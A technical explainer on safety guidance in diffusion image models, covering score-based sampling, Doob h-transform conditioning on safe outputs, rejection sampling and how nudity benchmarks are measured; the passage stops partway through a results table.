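# Safety guidance in diffusion models as conditioning of a stochastic process

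## How diffusion models generate images and how their safety is measured

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and using a neural network to remove it gradually, usually over a few dozen steps. Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two families of text-to-image models with public weights, work this way. The user types a prompt, and the program draws the starting noise at random. Different starting noise gives different pictures for the same prompt, so a model and a prompt together define a probability distribution over images.

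Developers do not want some of those images, such as nudity, gore, or copies of private photographs. They can retrain the network to forget such content, or they can filter prompts and finished images. Safety guidance instead changes the denoising steps while they run, usually without changing the network's weights.

Complete success for such a method has a precise meaning. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of images that the model would have made for a given prompt. Delete the unsafe images and scale up the rest so that the probabilities again sum to one:

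$$p_{\text{safe}}(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}_{\text{safe}}(x)\,p(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int \mathbf{1}_{\text{safe}}(x)\,p(x)\,dx .$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{\text{safe}}(x)$ is 1 for a safe image and 0 for an unsafe one, and $Z$ is the share of the original model's output that is safe. *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines the safe distribution this way. Safe images keep their relative probabilities, so if the model's safe images include two watercolours for every photograph, samples from $p_{\text{safe}}$ do too. Anyone can sample from $p_{\text{safe}}$ by generating images until one is safe. That takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, or about 26 when 96.2% of the output is unsafe.

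Many safety methods take a looser approach. They start from a direction that points towards unwanted content and push each sample the opposite way. This can greatly reduce the number of unsafe images, but it doesn't guarantee that the results follow $p_{\text{safe}}$. The push may be too weak to remove all unsafe images, or so strong that a request for a woman on a beach produces an empty beach. It therefore matters whether a method samples from the safe part of what the model would have made or only pushes samples away from unwanted content.

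A softer target lies between these two. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats a wide range of guidance methods as approximate samplers from $p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\tau}/C$, where $r$ is a reward, $\tau$ is a temperature and $C$ is a normalising constant. If safe images have a reward of 1 and unsafe images 0, the odds of a safe image rise by a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$, while the relative odds of any two safe images stay the same. As $\tau$ shrinks to zero, the target becomes $p_{\text{safe}}$. A method that misses $p_{\text{safe}}$ can therefore still have a well-defined target, though many methods do not.

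### From image to noise and back

The mathematics begins with the opposite of generation. The forward process takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ until nothing recognisable remains:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon .$$

The time $t$ runs from 0 (the finished image) to 1 (pure noise), though implementations often number the steps from 0 to 1000. As $t$ increases, $\alpha_t$ falls towards zero and $\sigma_t$ grows. In continuous form, the process is a stochastic differential equation, $dx = f(t)\,x\,dt + g(t)\,dW$, where the first term shrinks the image slightly at each instant and the second adds a little fresh noise.

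Generation runs this backwards. Write $p_t$ for the density of noisy images at level $t$. A classical theorem on time reversal, which Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, make the foundation of their account, gives the reverse process:

$$dx = \left[f(t)\,x - g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\right]dt + g(t)\,d\overline{W},$$

with $t$ now running from 1 down to 0. "Early" in sampling therefore means high noise. The developer chose $f$ and $g$, so the only unknown is $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, the score. It is the direction in which noisy images become more probable, and because $dt$ is negative here, the score term moves the sample uphill, towards denser regions.

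The score has a second reading that matters a great deal for safety work. Since the noise is Gaussian, $p_t(x_t)$ is an average over clean images $x_0$ of Gaussian bumps centred at $\alpha_t x_0$. Differentiating one bump with respect to $x_t$ multiplies it by $(\alpha_t x_0 - x_t)/\sigma_t^2$. Averaging over the clean images that could have produced $x_t$, and dividing by $p_t(x_t)$, gives

$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x_t) = \frac{\alpha_t\,\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] - x_t}{\sigma_t^2},$$

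which rearranges into Tweedie's formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] = \frac{1}{\alpha_t}\left(x_t + \sigma_t^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x_t)\right).$$

The left-hand side is the predicted clean image, the model's average guess of the finished picture given the current noisy one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it as one uphill step on the log-density, with step size $\sigma_t^2$.

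The predicted clean image is literally an average. If the training data consisted of just two one-pixel images, with values $+1$ and $-1$, the prediction would be $\tanh(\alpha_t x_t/\sigma_t^2)$. This is near 0 early in sampling, a grey pixel that occurs nowhere in the data, and gets close to $+1$ or $-1$ only late in sampling, when $\sigma_t$ is small. Real models behave in the same way. Their first predictions are blurs of many possible pictures, so a detector that inspects them receives inputs unlike any image it was trained on.

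In practice the network is trained to predict the noise $\epsilon$ from $x_t$, with squared error as the loss, rather than to learn either quantity directly. The prediction that minimizes this loss is the average noise given $x_t$, which equals $-\sigma_t$ times the score. At a given $x_t$, the noise prediction, the score and the predicted clean image are therefore equivalent, and a change to one determines the change to the others. If a safety method adds a vector $\delta$ to the score, it adds $\sigma_t^2\delta/\alpha_t$ to the predicted clean image. With this conversion, methods written in different notations can be compared.

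### Latent spaces and samplers

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, so it runs the diffusion process on compressed images instead of pixels. An autoencoder, trained beforehand, compresses each image into a smaller array of numbers called a latent, and a decoder turns the final latent into a picture. The equations stay the same, but $x_t$ is now a noisy latent. This matters for safety because an ordinary image classifier can't be applied directly to the predicted clean latent. A method that checks for unsafe content midway through generation must either decode the latent first or use a detector trained on latents.

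Samplers differ in how much randomness they inject along the way. The reverse equation above is stochastic, and the sampler called DDPM is a step-by-step version of it: two runs from the same starting noise end in different images. A deterministic alternative, the probability-flow equation, drops the noise and halves the score term:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(t)\,x - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x).$$

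Individual paths look quite different under the two equations, but at every noise level the samples have the same distribution $p_t$. The deterministic form of the DDIM sampler approximates the second equation. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe a family of equations between these two, in which injecting more noise shrinks errors that built up earlier but increases discretisation errors.

Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use flow matching. Their networks learn a velocity, the direction and speed at which a sample should move between noise and image, and the standard sampler follows it. For the Gaussian paths these models use, the velocity contains the same information as the score or the noise estimate. *Saddle-Free Guidance* (2025) converts the velocity $v$ of FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium into a noise estimate with $\epsilon = x + (1-t)\,v$, applies its guidance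 to that estimate, and converts the result back. A safety method that edits the score can be applied to a flow model in the same way.

### Guidance

So far nothing steers the sample towards a particular kind of picture. Let $y$ be a label, such as "dog". Bayes' rule at noise level $t$ reads

$$p_t(x \mid y) = \frac{p_t(x)\,p_t(y \mid x)}{p(y)} .$$

Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to $x$. The denominator does not depend on $x$ and drops out:

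$$\underbrace{\nabla_x \log p_t(x \mid y)}_{\text{conditional score}} = \underbrace{\nabla_x \log p_t(x)}_{\text{model's score}} + \underbrace{\nabla_x \log p_t(y \mid x)}_{\text{classifier gradient}}.$$

The first term is the score the model already computes. The second is the gradient of a classifier that estimates, from a noisy image, the probability that the finished image will have the label $y$. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol turned this into classifier guidance in 2021. They trained a classifier on noisy images, multiplied its gradient by a guidance weight, and added the result to the score. With a perfect classifier and a weight of 1, the sum is the true conditional score. Higher weights produce images that look cleaner but are less varied.

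The derivation holds for any condition $y$, not only a kind of object. If $y$ stands for "the finished image is safe", the second term becomes the exact correction for safety, and adding it amounts to a Doob $h$-transform, the standard way in probability theory to condition a random process on its outcome. This correction is difficult to compute because it requires $p_t(\text{safe} \mid x)$ at every noise level.

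Text-to-image models mostly use a variant that needs no classifier. In classifier-free guidance, due to Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans, one network learns to denoise both with the prompt $c$ and without it, and the sampler extrapolates from one prediction through the other:

$$\tilde{s}(x_t) = s(x_t) + \lambda\left[s(x_t, c) - s(x_t)\right],$$

where $s$ is the network's estimate of the score. By Bayes' rule the bracket estimates $\nabla_x \log p_t(c \mid x_t)$, so an implicit classifier does the steering. A scale of $\lambda = 0$ ignores the prompt and $\lambda = 1$ gives the ordinary conditional score; in practice users set it well above 1, because images then match the prompt more closely. (Some papers write the scale as $w = \lambda - 1$, so published values can differ by one for the same sampler.)

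At each fixed noise level, $\tilde{s}$ is the score of $p_t(x)\,p_t(c \mid x)^{\lambda}$, which counts the prompt $\lambda$ times. But adding noise and then raising a probability to a power gives a different result from doing them in the opposite order, so these densities are not the noised versions of any single distribution, and the sampler does not follow them from one level to the next. Guidance with a scale above 1 therefore does not sample from $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{\lambda}$, which matters for safety methods that copy the formula. Mirafzali and Marinescu collect results showing that in simple settings guidance pushes samples to the extremes of the region that fits the prompt, and that for Gaussian mixtures it raises classification confidence while reducing diversity. They conclude that guidance is a controlled departure from exact conditioning.

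This also affects what $p$ should mean in the definition of $p_{\text{safe}}$. Deployments of Stable Diffusion almost always use classifier-free guidance, so $p$ should be the distribution that the usual sampler produces at its usual guidance scale, including any distortions. A safety method need not correct these distortions, but it should not add others.

### Measuring safety

Comparing a method's output with $p_{\text{safe}}$ directly would require many safe samples per prompt and a way to measure the distance between two sets of images. Papers on safety guidance generally use simpler measurements, most of them about nudity. Kim and colleagues use a protocol that several later papers share. They generate images from adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a model produce nudity despite its safeguards, and run NudeNet, an open-source nudity detector, on the results. The attack success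 rate (ASR) is the share of images to which NudeNet assigns a nude-class probability above 0.6. The toxic rate is the mean of that probability over all images. Lower values are better for both.

The prompts come from three collections. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any safety method, the figures of Kim and colleagues are:

| Prompt set | Prompts | ASR | Toxic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 79 | 0.797 | 0.809 |
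| UnlearnDiff | 116 | 0.809 | 0.845 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1,000 | 0.962 | 0.956 |

These are the "unguided" rates against which later methods count their gains. The word refers to safety guidance only, since classifier-free guidance was on.

Rates measured on the small prompt sets can vary a lot by chance. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), which adds a control layer to existing safety methods, reports 95% confidence intervals of about three percentage points either way for rates on the 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so a rate near 0.3 on the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts would have an interval of about ten points either way. Differences of a few points on that set are therefore weak evidence that two methods differ.

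Content other than nudity gets less attention. To measure it, Kim and colleagues use the CoPro prompts, which cover seven categories from harassment to violence, and a classifier called Q16 that estimates the probability that an image is inappropriate. Unguided Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 0.223 on these prompts, and self-harm is the highest category at 0.319.

A model that answered every prompt with a grey square would score a perfect zero on all of this, so papers also measure quality on harmless prompts. These come from COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) passes real and generated images through a recognition network, fits a Gaussian to each set of features, and computes

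$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r - \mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

from the two means and covariances; lower is better. The CLIP score measures how closely an image matches its prompt, as the similarity between their embeddings in a model trained on image-caption pairs; higher is better. Unguided Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 25.04 and a CLIP score of 31.38 in this protocol, which goes by the name COCO-30K although it uses only 10,000 prompts and images. The number matters, because FID depends heavily on sample size. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, a method that retrains the text encoder, report an FID of 13.96 for their model on 5,000 COCO samples and 46.50 for the same configuration on 1,000.

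These metrics don't measure what the safety method generates in place of an unsafe image, so they can't be used to answer the question about $p_{\text{safe}}$. ASR measures only whether a detector flags an image, and FID and CLIP score are computed on prompts where the method should not need to intervene. A related experiment by Farashah and colleagues suggests how much this omission can hide. They tested methods that make a model forget particular celebrities, where an image with no face counts as a success. With ESD, an older fine-tuning method, only 66% to 74% of the images for the erased celebrities contained a detectable face, so part of its apparent success came from leaving the face out. With two other methods, more than 98% of the images contained one.

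Papers also define ASR differently, so comparing rates is safe within one paper's table but risky across papers. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) counts an image as exposed when any label on a chosen list of body parts scores at least 0.50. Farashah and colleagues keep the 0.6 threshold for most prompts but lower it to 0.45 for MMA-Diffusion, where they report 93.2% for unguided Stable Diffusion 1.4. A lower threshold can only raise the rate on a given set of images, yet their rate is below the 96.2% in the table, so something else in the set-up must also differ. On their Ring-A-Bell prompts, the same model reaches 98.1%, compared with 79.7% above.

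The results also depend on the detector. For *Decoupled Safety Control*, five PhD students labelled 1,000 MMA-Diffusion images per method without knowing which method had made them. With one combination of existing safeguards, NudeNet flagged 29.7% of the images and the students flagged 44.1%. With another, the figures were 42.3% and 47.9%. Both NudeNet and the students flagged fewer images from the first combination, but the difference was 12.6 percentage points for NudeNet and 3.8 for the students.

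Nearly all of this work uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. In October 2026, *Decoupled Safety Control* still used it for its main experiments, with the DDPM sampler and 50 steps. Keeping the same model allows new methods to be compared directly with old ones, but this model is unusually easy to attack with these prompts. Kim and colleagues measured an unguided ASR of only 0.304 for Stable Diffusion 3 on Ring-A-Bell, which leaves much less for a safety method to remove.

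Newer work has started to cover a wider range of models. Farashah and colleagues also test Stable Diffusion 3.5-large and FLUX.1-dev, with unguided rates of 38% to 47% and 59% to 72%, respectively. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) reports 0.847 on Ring-A-Bell for FLUX-Schnell, a version that needs only a few steps, so recent models are not uniformly harder to attack. *FlowGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting unsafe images during generation, includes Z-Image, another recent open model.

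The detector is a bigger problem on these models. Farashah and colleagues found that NudeNet flagged clothed people in FLUX images because of bare shoulders or midriffs, and they also rated the images with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, NudeNet classified 67.9% of the unguided FLUX images as unsafe, and LlavaGuard 11.5%. LlavaGuard applies a different standard, since it does not treat exposed skin as unsafe in itself, and neither classifier gives the true rate. The sixfold difference between their baseline rates is larger than most of the improvements that safety papers report.

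## Exact conditioning on a safe outcome: Doob's h-transform

Suppose someone pauses the sampler partway through a run, with a noisy image $x$ at noise level $t$. The run could still end in many different pictures, because the sampler has more random noise to inject. Some share of those endings is safe:

$$h(x,t) = \Pr(x_0 \text{ is safe} \mid x_t = x).$$

This is the safe probability, and it assumes that sampling continues without any safety method. For a finished image it is 1 or 0. At the start it is close to $P(\text{safe})$, the overall share of safe output, written $Z$ above, because pure noise carries almost no information about the final image. In between, it rises and falls as the image takes shape. Its expected value after the next step always equals its current value, as with any consistent forecast.

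If we know $h$, we can condition the whole process on a safe ending using the $h$-transform, which Joseph Doob introduced for Brownian motion in 1957. *A framework for conditional diffusion modelling with applications in protein design* (Didi, Vargas and colleagues, 2023) uses the transform to unify several ways of conditioning diffusion models, and shows that many existing guidance methods amount to different approximations of $h$.

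### The exact correction

With "safe" as the condition, Bayes' rule gives the density of noisy images that come from safe pictures:

$$p_t(x \mid \text{safe}) = \frac{p_t(x)\,h(x,t)}{P(\text{safe})}.$$

The gradient of its logarithm splits into two terms, as for any other condition:

$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x \mid \text{safe}) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x) + \nabla_x \log h(x,t).$$

The last term is the exact correction, and it points toward states from which a safe ending is more likely. Since it equals $\nabla h / h$, its length depends on how fast $h$ changes relative to its value. If nearly every continuation is safe, $h$ is flat and close to 1, and the correction is almost zero. For a prompt that never produces unsafe images, the correction is always zero, so an exact method would not change how those images are sampled.

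Tweedie's formula gives the correction a more visual meaning. Applying it to both scores and subtracting yields

$$\nabla_x \log h(x,t) = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t = x,\ \text{safe}] - \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t = x]\Big).$$

The corrected sampler moves toward the average of the safe images that could have produced the current noisy image, whereas the ordinary sampler moves toward the average of all such images, safe or not.

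Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, condition a denoising step by multiplying the probability of each possible next state $x'$ by $h(x')/h(x)$, where $h$ is the probability of a safe ending from a given state at its noise level. An unconditioned step draws $x'$ from a narrow Gaussian with variance $g(t)^2\Delta t$, and $\log h$ is nearly linear over such a narrow range. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function shifts its mean without changing its variance. Conditioning therefore shifts the mean of the step by approximately $g(t)^2\Delta t\,\nabla\log h$ and leaves the injected noise unchanged.

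The reweighting is exact for steps of any size, but the push is exact only as the steps become infinitely small. Uehara and colleagues describe samplers that use the reweighting directly. These samplers draw several candidates for the next state and choose among them according to an estimate of their future reward, which for safety would be $h$.

### The same correction in terms of unsafe images

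Many safety methods start from a description of unwanted images, so it helps to write the correction in those terms. Let $q = 1 - h$ be the probability of an unsafe ending. Then

$$\nabla \log h = \nabla \log (1-q) = -\frac{\nabla q}{1-q} = -\frac{q}{1-q}\,\nabla \log q .$$

Bayes' rule for the unsafe class says that $\nabla \log q$ is the score of noisy unsafe images minus the model's score. Substituting this gives

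$$\nabla_x \log h = -\frac{q}{1-q}\Big[\nabla_x \log p_t(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \nabla_x \log p_t(x)\Big].$$

The bracketed term points towards unsafe images, and the minus sign makes it push samples away from them. The factor in front, the current odds of an unsafe ending, sets the strength of this push. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) builds a sampler around a weight of this kind, which grows only when a classifier becomes confident that the unwanted content is forming.

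A model with two possible outputs makes the formula concrete. Let the finished "image" be a single number, $+1$ (safe) with probability 90% or $-1$ (unsafe) with probability 10%. Take the noise level at which half of the signal's variance remains, so $\bar\alpha = \alpha_t^2 = 0.5$ and $\sigma_t^2 = 0.5$. Comparing the two Gaussian bumps centred at $\pm 0.707$ gives

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{1 + 9\,e^{2.83x}}, \qquad \nabla_x \log h = 2.83\,q(x).$$

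| Noisy sample $x$ | $q$ | Odds $q/(1-q)$ | Unsafe score minus model's score | Exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 0.653 | 1.88 | $-0.98$ | 1.85 |
| $0$ | 0.100 | 0.11 | $-2.55$ | 0.28 |
| $+1$ | 0.0065 | 0.0066 | $-2.81$ | 0.02 |

The difference between the two scores is largest at $x = +1$, where the sample is almost certainly safe already. The model's score there comes almost entirely from the safe image, so it is very different from the unsafe score. At $x = -1$ the two scores are similar because an unsafe ending is likely. The difference alone would therefore push hardest where there is least to correct. Multiplying it by the odds of an unsafe ending reverses this, because the odds fall by a factor of almost 300 between $-1$ and $+1$. The resulting correction is about 100 times larger at $x = -1$ than at $x = +1$.

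The correction also depends on the noise level. The general form of the factor 2.83 is $2\sqrt{\bar\alpha}/(1-\bar\alpha)$, which is 0.20 at $\bar\alpha = 0.01$ and 19 at $\bar\alpha = 0.9$. The exact correction is weak for every sample early in sampling and can be very strong later, but only for samples still likely to end unsafe.

Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, tested how much the size of the push matters. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with constraints such as a minimum share of red pixels. They trained classifiers on noisy images to estimate $h$ and guided with twice the exact weight. At least 98% of the resulting images met the constraint. Then they kept the direction of each push but replaced its size with the average across samples at that noise level. The success rate fell by 17.0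 to 18.5 percentage points for all three classifiers on both constraints. Making the size proportional to $1/h$ again recovered between a third and two thirds of the loss. Many guidance methods rescale their push to a fixed length, which discards information contained in the exact correction.

### The theorem and its conditions

The full result concerns the reverse equation with the correction added to the score:

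$$dx = \left[f(t)\,x - g(t)^2\big(\nabla_x \log p_t(x) + \nabla_x \log h(x,t)\big)\right]dt + g(t)\,d\overline{W}.$$

If this equation starts at $t = 1$ from $p_1(x)\,h(x,1)/P(\text{safe})$, the distribution of fully noised safe images, then the samples follow $p_t(x \mid \text{safe})$ at every noise level, and the finished images follow $p_{\text{safe}}$. Jaiswal and Farooque prove this under standard regularity conditions, for any set of safe images whose probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem requires an exact score, an exact $h$, the right starting distribution, a guidance weight of 1 and infinitely many steps. No real sampler meets all of these conditions.

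The starting distribution matters least. Samplers start from Gaussian noise because nobody can draw directly from noised safe images. Jaiswal and Farooque bound the error this causes by the total variation distance between the two starting distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. In the two-outcome example, starting at $\bar\alpha = 0.01$ gives a distance of 0.008. If 96.2% of the outputs were unsafe instead of 10%, the distance would be 0.077. This error only changes the proportions among safe images. In the theorem by Didi and colleagues, the corrected process starts from the ordinary distribution and still ends in the required set with probability one.

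Whether the score must be exact depends on the target distribution. With an exact score, the corrected sampler produces the training distribution restricted to safe images. Real networks make errors, and classifier-free guidance deliberately changes the score. Guo and colleagues prove a version of the result that allows for both. It conditions the process the network runs, provided that $h$ is the safe probability of that process. The output is then the model's distribution restricted to safe images, which is $p_{\text{safe}}$ as defined earlier. A stochastic sampler can therefore be conditioned exactly even with classifier-free guidance. However, $h$ is specific to one sampler, with its prompt, guidance scale and number of steps.

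An experiment by Jaiswal and Farooque shows how this can go wrong. They trained an estimator of $h$ on noised real images and compared its forecasts with the outcomes of the model's own runs. With 1,000 steps, its calibration error, the typical gap between forecast and observed frequencies, was 0.051 on both the model's runs and noised real images. Cutting the sampler to 100 steps raised the share of images that met the red-pixel constraint from 31.5% to 46.0%. The calibration error stayed at 0.049 on real images but tripled to 0.155 on the model's runs, because the 100-step sampler followed a different process from the one the estimator had learned.

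Guo and colleagues bound the effect of errors in $h$ itself. If an estimated correction is always within $\eta$ of the exact one, the total variation distance between the output and the model's $p_{\text{safe}}$ is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta\,g_{\max}$ for a process that runs from $t=1$ to $t=0$, where $g_{\max}$ is the largest noise coefficient. Starting from plain noise adds further error. The accuracy assumption is demanding because it must hold everywhere, including in states that the unguided sampler seldom visits.

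If the goal is to match the safe part of the training distribution, the model's original errors also matter, and the error bound multiplies them by $3/(2P(\text{safe}))$. That factor is 1.7 when 90% of the images are safe and 39 when 3.8% are. A model can therefore be accurate overall but have a badly distorted safe part for a prompt that almost always gives unsafe images, and restricting the model to safe outputs cannot correct that distortion.

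Many implementations also break the condition on the weight, using $w > 1$ to compensate for a weak estimate of $h$. The sampler then uses the gradient of $\log[p_t(x)\,h(x,t)^w]$. At $t = 0$, $h$ is 0 or 1, so the exponent makes no difference and these densities end at the right target. But as *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) explains, only a weight of 1 gives the score of a forward noising process. With larger weights, as in classifier-free guidance, the samples do not follow these densities from one noise level to the next.

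Computing $h$ is the hard part, because it is an average over every way the run could continue, and a sampler cannot explore them all at each step. Estimating $h$ from a few continuations works poorly when safe endings are rare. If $h = 0.038$, then 20 trial runs have a 46% chance of producing no safe image, in which case the estimated $\log h$ is minus infinity. *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the logarithm of an average over a finite number of trials is biased even when the average itself is not. Learning $h$ in advance avoids the repeated trials but requires training a separate estimator.

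### Deterministic samplers

The probability-flow equation and the standard samplers for flow-matching models add no noise along the way. Only one ending is possible from a given $x$, so the sampler's own probability of a safe outcome is 0 or 1 everywhere. Its gradient is zero except at the border between the safe and unsafe regions, where it does not exist. In *h-Flow*, a method for editing images, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the single step. Without noise, only one next state is possible, so there is nothing to reweight and the $h$-transform is undefined.

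The conditional score still exists, however, because it depends only on the forward process. Noising the safe images gives $p_t(x \mid \text{safe})$ regardless of how anyone later runs the sampler. Its score can go straight into the probability-flow equation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(t)\,x - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g(t)^2\big[\nabla_x \log p_t(x) + \nabla_x \log h(x,t)\big].$$

With exact scores and the right starting distribution, the samples again follow $p_t(x \mid \text{safe})$ at every noise level. The function $h$ must come from the noising process, where it is the probability that the clean image that produced $x$ was safe. For rectified flow, where $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, Guo and colleagues construct a stochastic process with the same distribution at each noise level, condition it, and convert the result back into a deterministic process. This changes the velocity from $v$ to $v - \frac{t}{1-t}\nabla_x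 \log h$.

In the two-outcome example at $\bar\alpha = 0.5$, every deterministic run below about $-0.51$ ends at $-1$, and every run above it ends at $+1$. A run at $x = -1$ will therefore end unsafe without correction. But only 65% of the noisy samples at $x = -1$ come from the unsafe image, and the correction uses this 65%.

The argument for deterministic samplers requires the network's output to be the true score of a noised distribution. Under classifier-free guidance with a scale above 1, the guided output is no longer such a score, so adding $\nabla\log h$ is only an approximation, even if $h$ is exact. A stochastic sampler can avoid this problem by taking $h$ to be the probability that its own process ends in a safe output, but for a deterministic sampler that probability has no useful gradient.

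### The smallest change that makes every image safe

There are many ways to alter a sampler so that it always ends in a safe image. Exact conditioning is the one that changes it least. Let $P$ be the ordinary sampler's distribution over complete runs, from the starting noise to the finished picture, and let $Q$ be the distribution after some alteration. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is the average of $\log(Q/P)$ over runs drawn from $Q$. It is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise. Conditioning on safety divides the probability of every safe run by $P(\text{safe})$, so for any $Q$ that always ends safely,

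$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathrm{KL}\big(Q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \text{safe})\big) - \log P(\text{safe}).$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $Q$ is the exactly conditioned process, so any method that always produces safe images must change the process by at least $-\log P(\text{safe})$. Any change beyond that is the method's divergence from exact conditioning. The minimum is 0.105 nats (units of KL divergence with natural logarithms) if 10% of the outputs are unsafe, and 3.27 nats if 96.2% are unsafe, as for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the MMA-Diffusion prompts.

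In control theory, the same fact becomes a problem of minimising effort, with the guidance as a force applied to the sample. Takakura and colleagues show that the KL divergence over complete runs equals the expected squared size of the guidance, divided by twice the noise variance and added up over time. The same push therefore adds less to the divergence when the sampler injects more noise. Mirafzali and Marinescu derive the force that minimises this divergence plus a penalty on the final state. The smallest achievable value of that sum from state $x$ at time $t$ onward, $V(x,t)$, satisfies a nonlinear equation. Substituting $V = -\log h$ makes the equation linear, and its solution $h$ is an expected value over unguided runs. With no penalty for safe images and an infinite one for unsafe images, $h$ is the safe probability and the best force is the exact correction.

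Therefore $-\log h(x,t)$ is the least effort that guarantees a safe outcome from the current state. In the two-outcome example, it is 1.06 nats at $x=-1$ and 0.0065 nats at $x=+1$. This calculation takes the starting noise as given. To reach the overall minimum exactly, the designer must either adjust the starting distribution too or make the starting noise independent of the result. Takakura and colleagues do the latter with a noise schedule they call memoryless.

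A method that tolerates some unsafe images can make do with less. Reducing the unsafe share from $1-P(\text{safe})$ to $u$ costs at least

$$u\log\frac{u}{1-P(\text{safe})} + (1-u)\log\frac{1-u}{P(\text{safe})}.$$

Reducing the share of unsafe images from 96.2% to 30%, for instance, requires a KL divergence from the model of at least 1.69 nats, about half of what complete safety requires. The soft target from the previous section reaches this minimum when the reward is 1 for safe images and 0 for unsafe ones. Uehara and colleagues characterise that target as the distribution that maximises expected reward minus the temperature $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the model. Lowering $\tau$ therefore increases the share of safe images but moves the distribution further from the model.

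### Rejection sampling

The simple alternative from the previous section, generating images until one is safe, is called rejection sampling. An attempt produces the image $x$ and passes the check with probability $\mathbf{1}_{\text{safe}}(x)\,p(x)$. Dividing by the total probability of passing gives $p_{\text{safe}}(x)$. The method needs no score, gradient or estimate of $h$. It is exact for stochastic and deterministic samplers, with any number of steps and any guidance scale, because it does not change the sampler.

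The only drawback of rejection sampling is computing time. It takes $1/P(\text{safe})$ attempts on average, which is about 26 when 96.2% of a prompt's images are unsafe and 1.1 when 10% are. Harmless prompts rarely need a second attempt, so almost all the extra computation goes to prompts that mostly produce unsafe images. A service could also stop after a fixed number of attempts and return nothing. With a limit of 100, a prompt with 96.2% unsafe images would fail about 2% of the time, and the images users did receive would still follow $p_{\text{safe}}$ exactly.

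Guidance can be more efficient than rejection sampling when the desired outcome is rare. Jaiswal and Farooque set a red-pixel constraint that only 1.7% of the model's images met, so rejection needed about 59 images per success. Guidance with a learned $h$ and a weight of 2 met the constraint in 95.5% to 99.0% of cases and used 53 to 55 times less sampling time per successful image. It was not exact, because $h$ was only an estimate and the weight differed from the one in the theorem.

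Two approaches make the conditioning exact again while keeping some of the reduction in computation. The first, sequential Monte Carlo, runs many samples in parallel, weights each by how much its estimated safe probability has changed, and regularly replaces low-weight samples with copies of high-weight ones. The weights also correct for any guidance applied during sampling. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu, such samplers become exact as the number of parallel samples grows, even when the estimate of $h$ is imperfect.

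The other approach is to guide softly and then reject unsafe images. If the guided sampler follows the soft target, it raises the odds of a safe image without changing the relative proportions of safe images, so the accepted images follow $p_{\text{safe}}$ exactly. With $\tau = 1/4$, the odds of a safe image rise by a factor of 55. For the prompt with 3.8% safe output, the acceptance rate becomes 68%, and the average number of attempts falls from 26 to 1.5. This works only to the extent that the guided sampler follows the soft target. If the guidance favours some safe images over others, the accepted images have the same bias.

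If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), no fast method of conditional sampling works for every diffusion model and every condition. This follows from results that Mirafzali and Marinescu describe on a related problem, sampling images that agree with a noisy measurement. Under that assumption, there are distributions for which ordinary diffusion sampling is fast but even approximate conditional sampling is not. Under the stronger assumption that some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, rejection sampling is essentially optimal in the worst case. Natural images need not behave like these constructed cases.

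### Guarantees about distributions and guarantees about membership

"Guaranteed safe" can mean two things. A distributional guarantee is a proof that the outputs follow $p_{\text{safe}}$, exactly or within a stated error. A membership guarantee is a proof that every output lies in a specified safe set, however the outputs are distributed within it. Exact conditioning and rejection sampling provide both guarantees.

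A sampler can have either guarantee without the other. A program that returns a grey square for every prompt has a membership guarantee, but its outputs do not follow $p_{\text{safe}}$. A sampler whose distribution is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of $p_{\text{safe}}$ has a distributional guarantee, but up to 1% of its images may be unsafe. Barrier functions, which control engineers use to keep a system inside a permitted region, are designed to ensure membership and do not by themselves preserve the distribution.

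The difference shows up in measurements by Jaiswal and Farooque on a more common red-pixel constraint, which about 31% of the model's images met without guidance. Here FID measures the distance from real images that meet the constraint:

| Method | Images that meet the constraint | FID |
|---|---|---|
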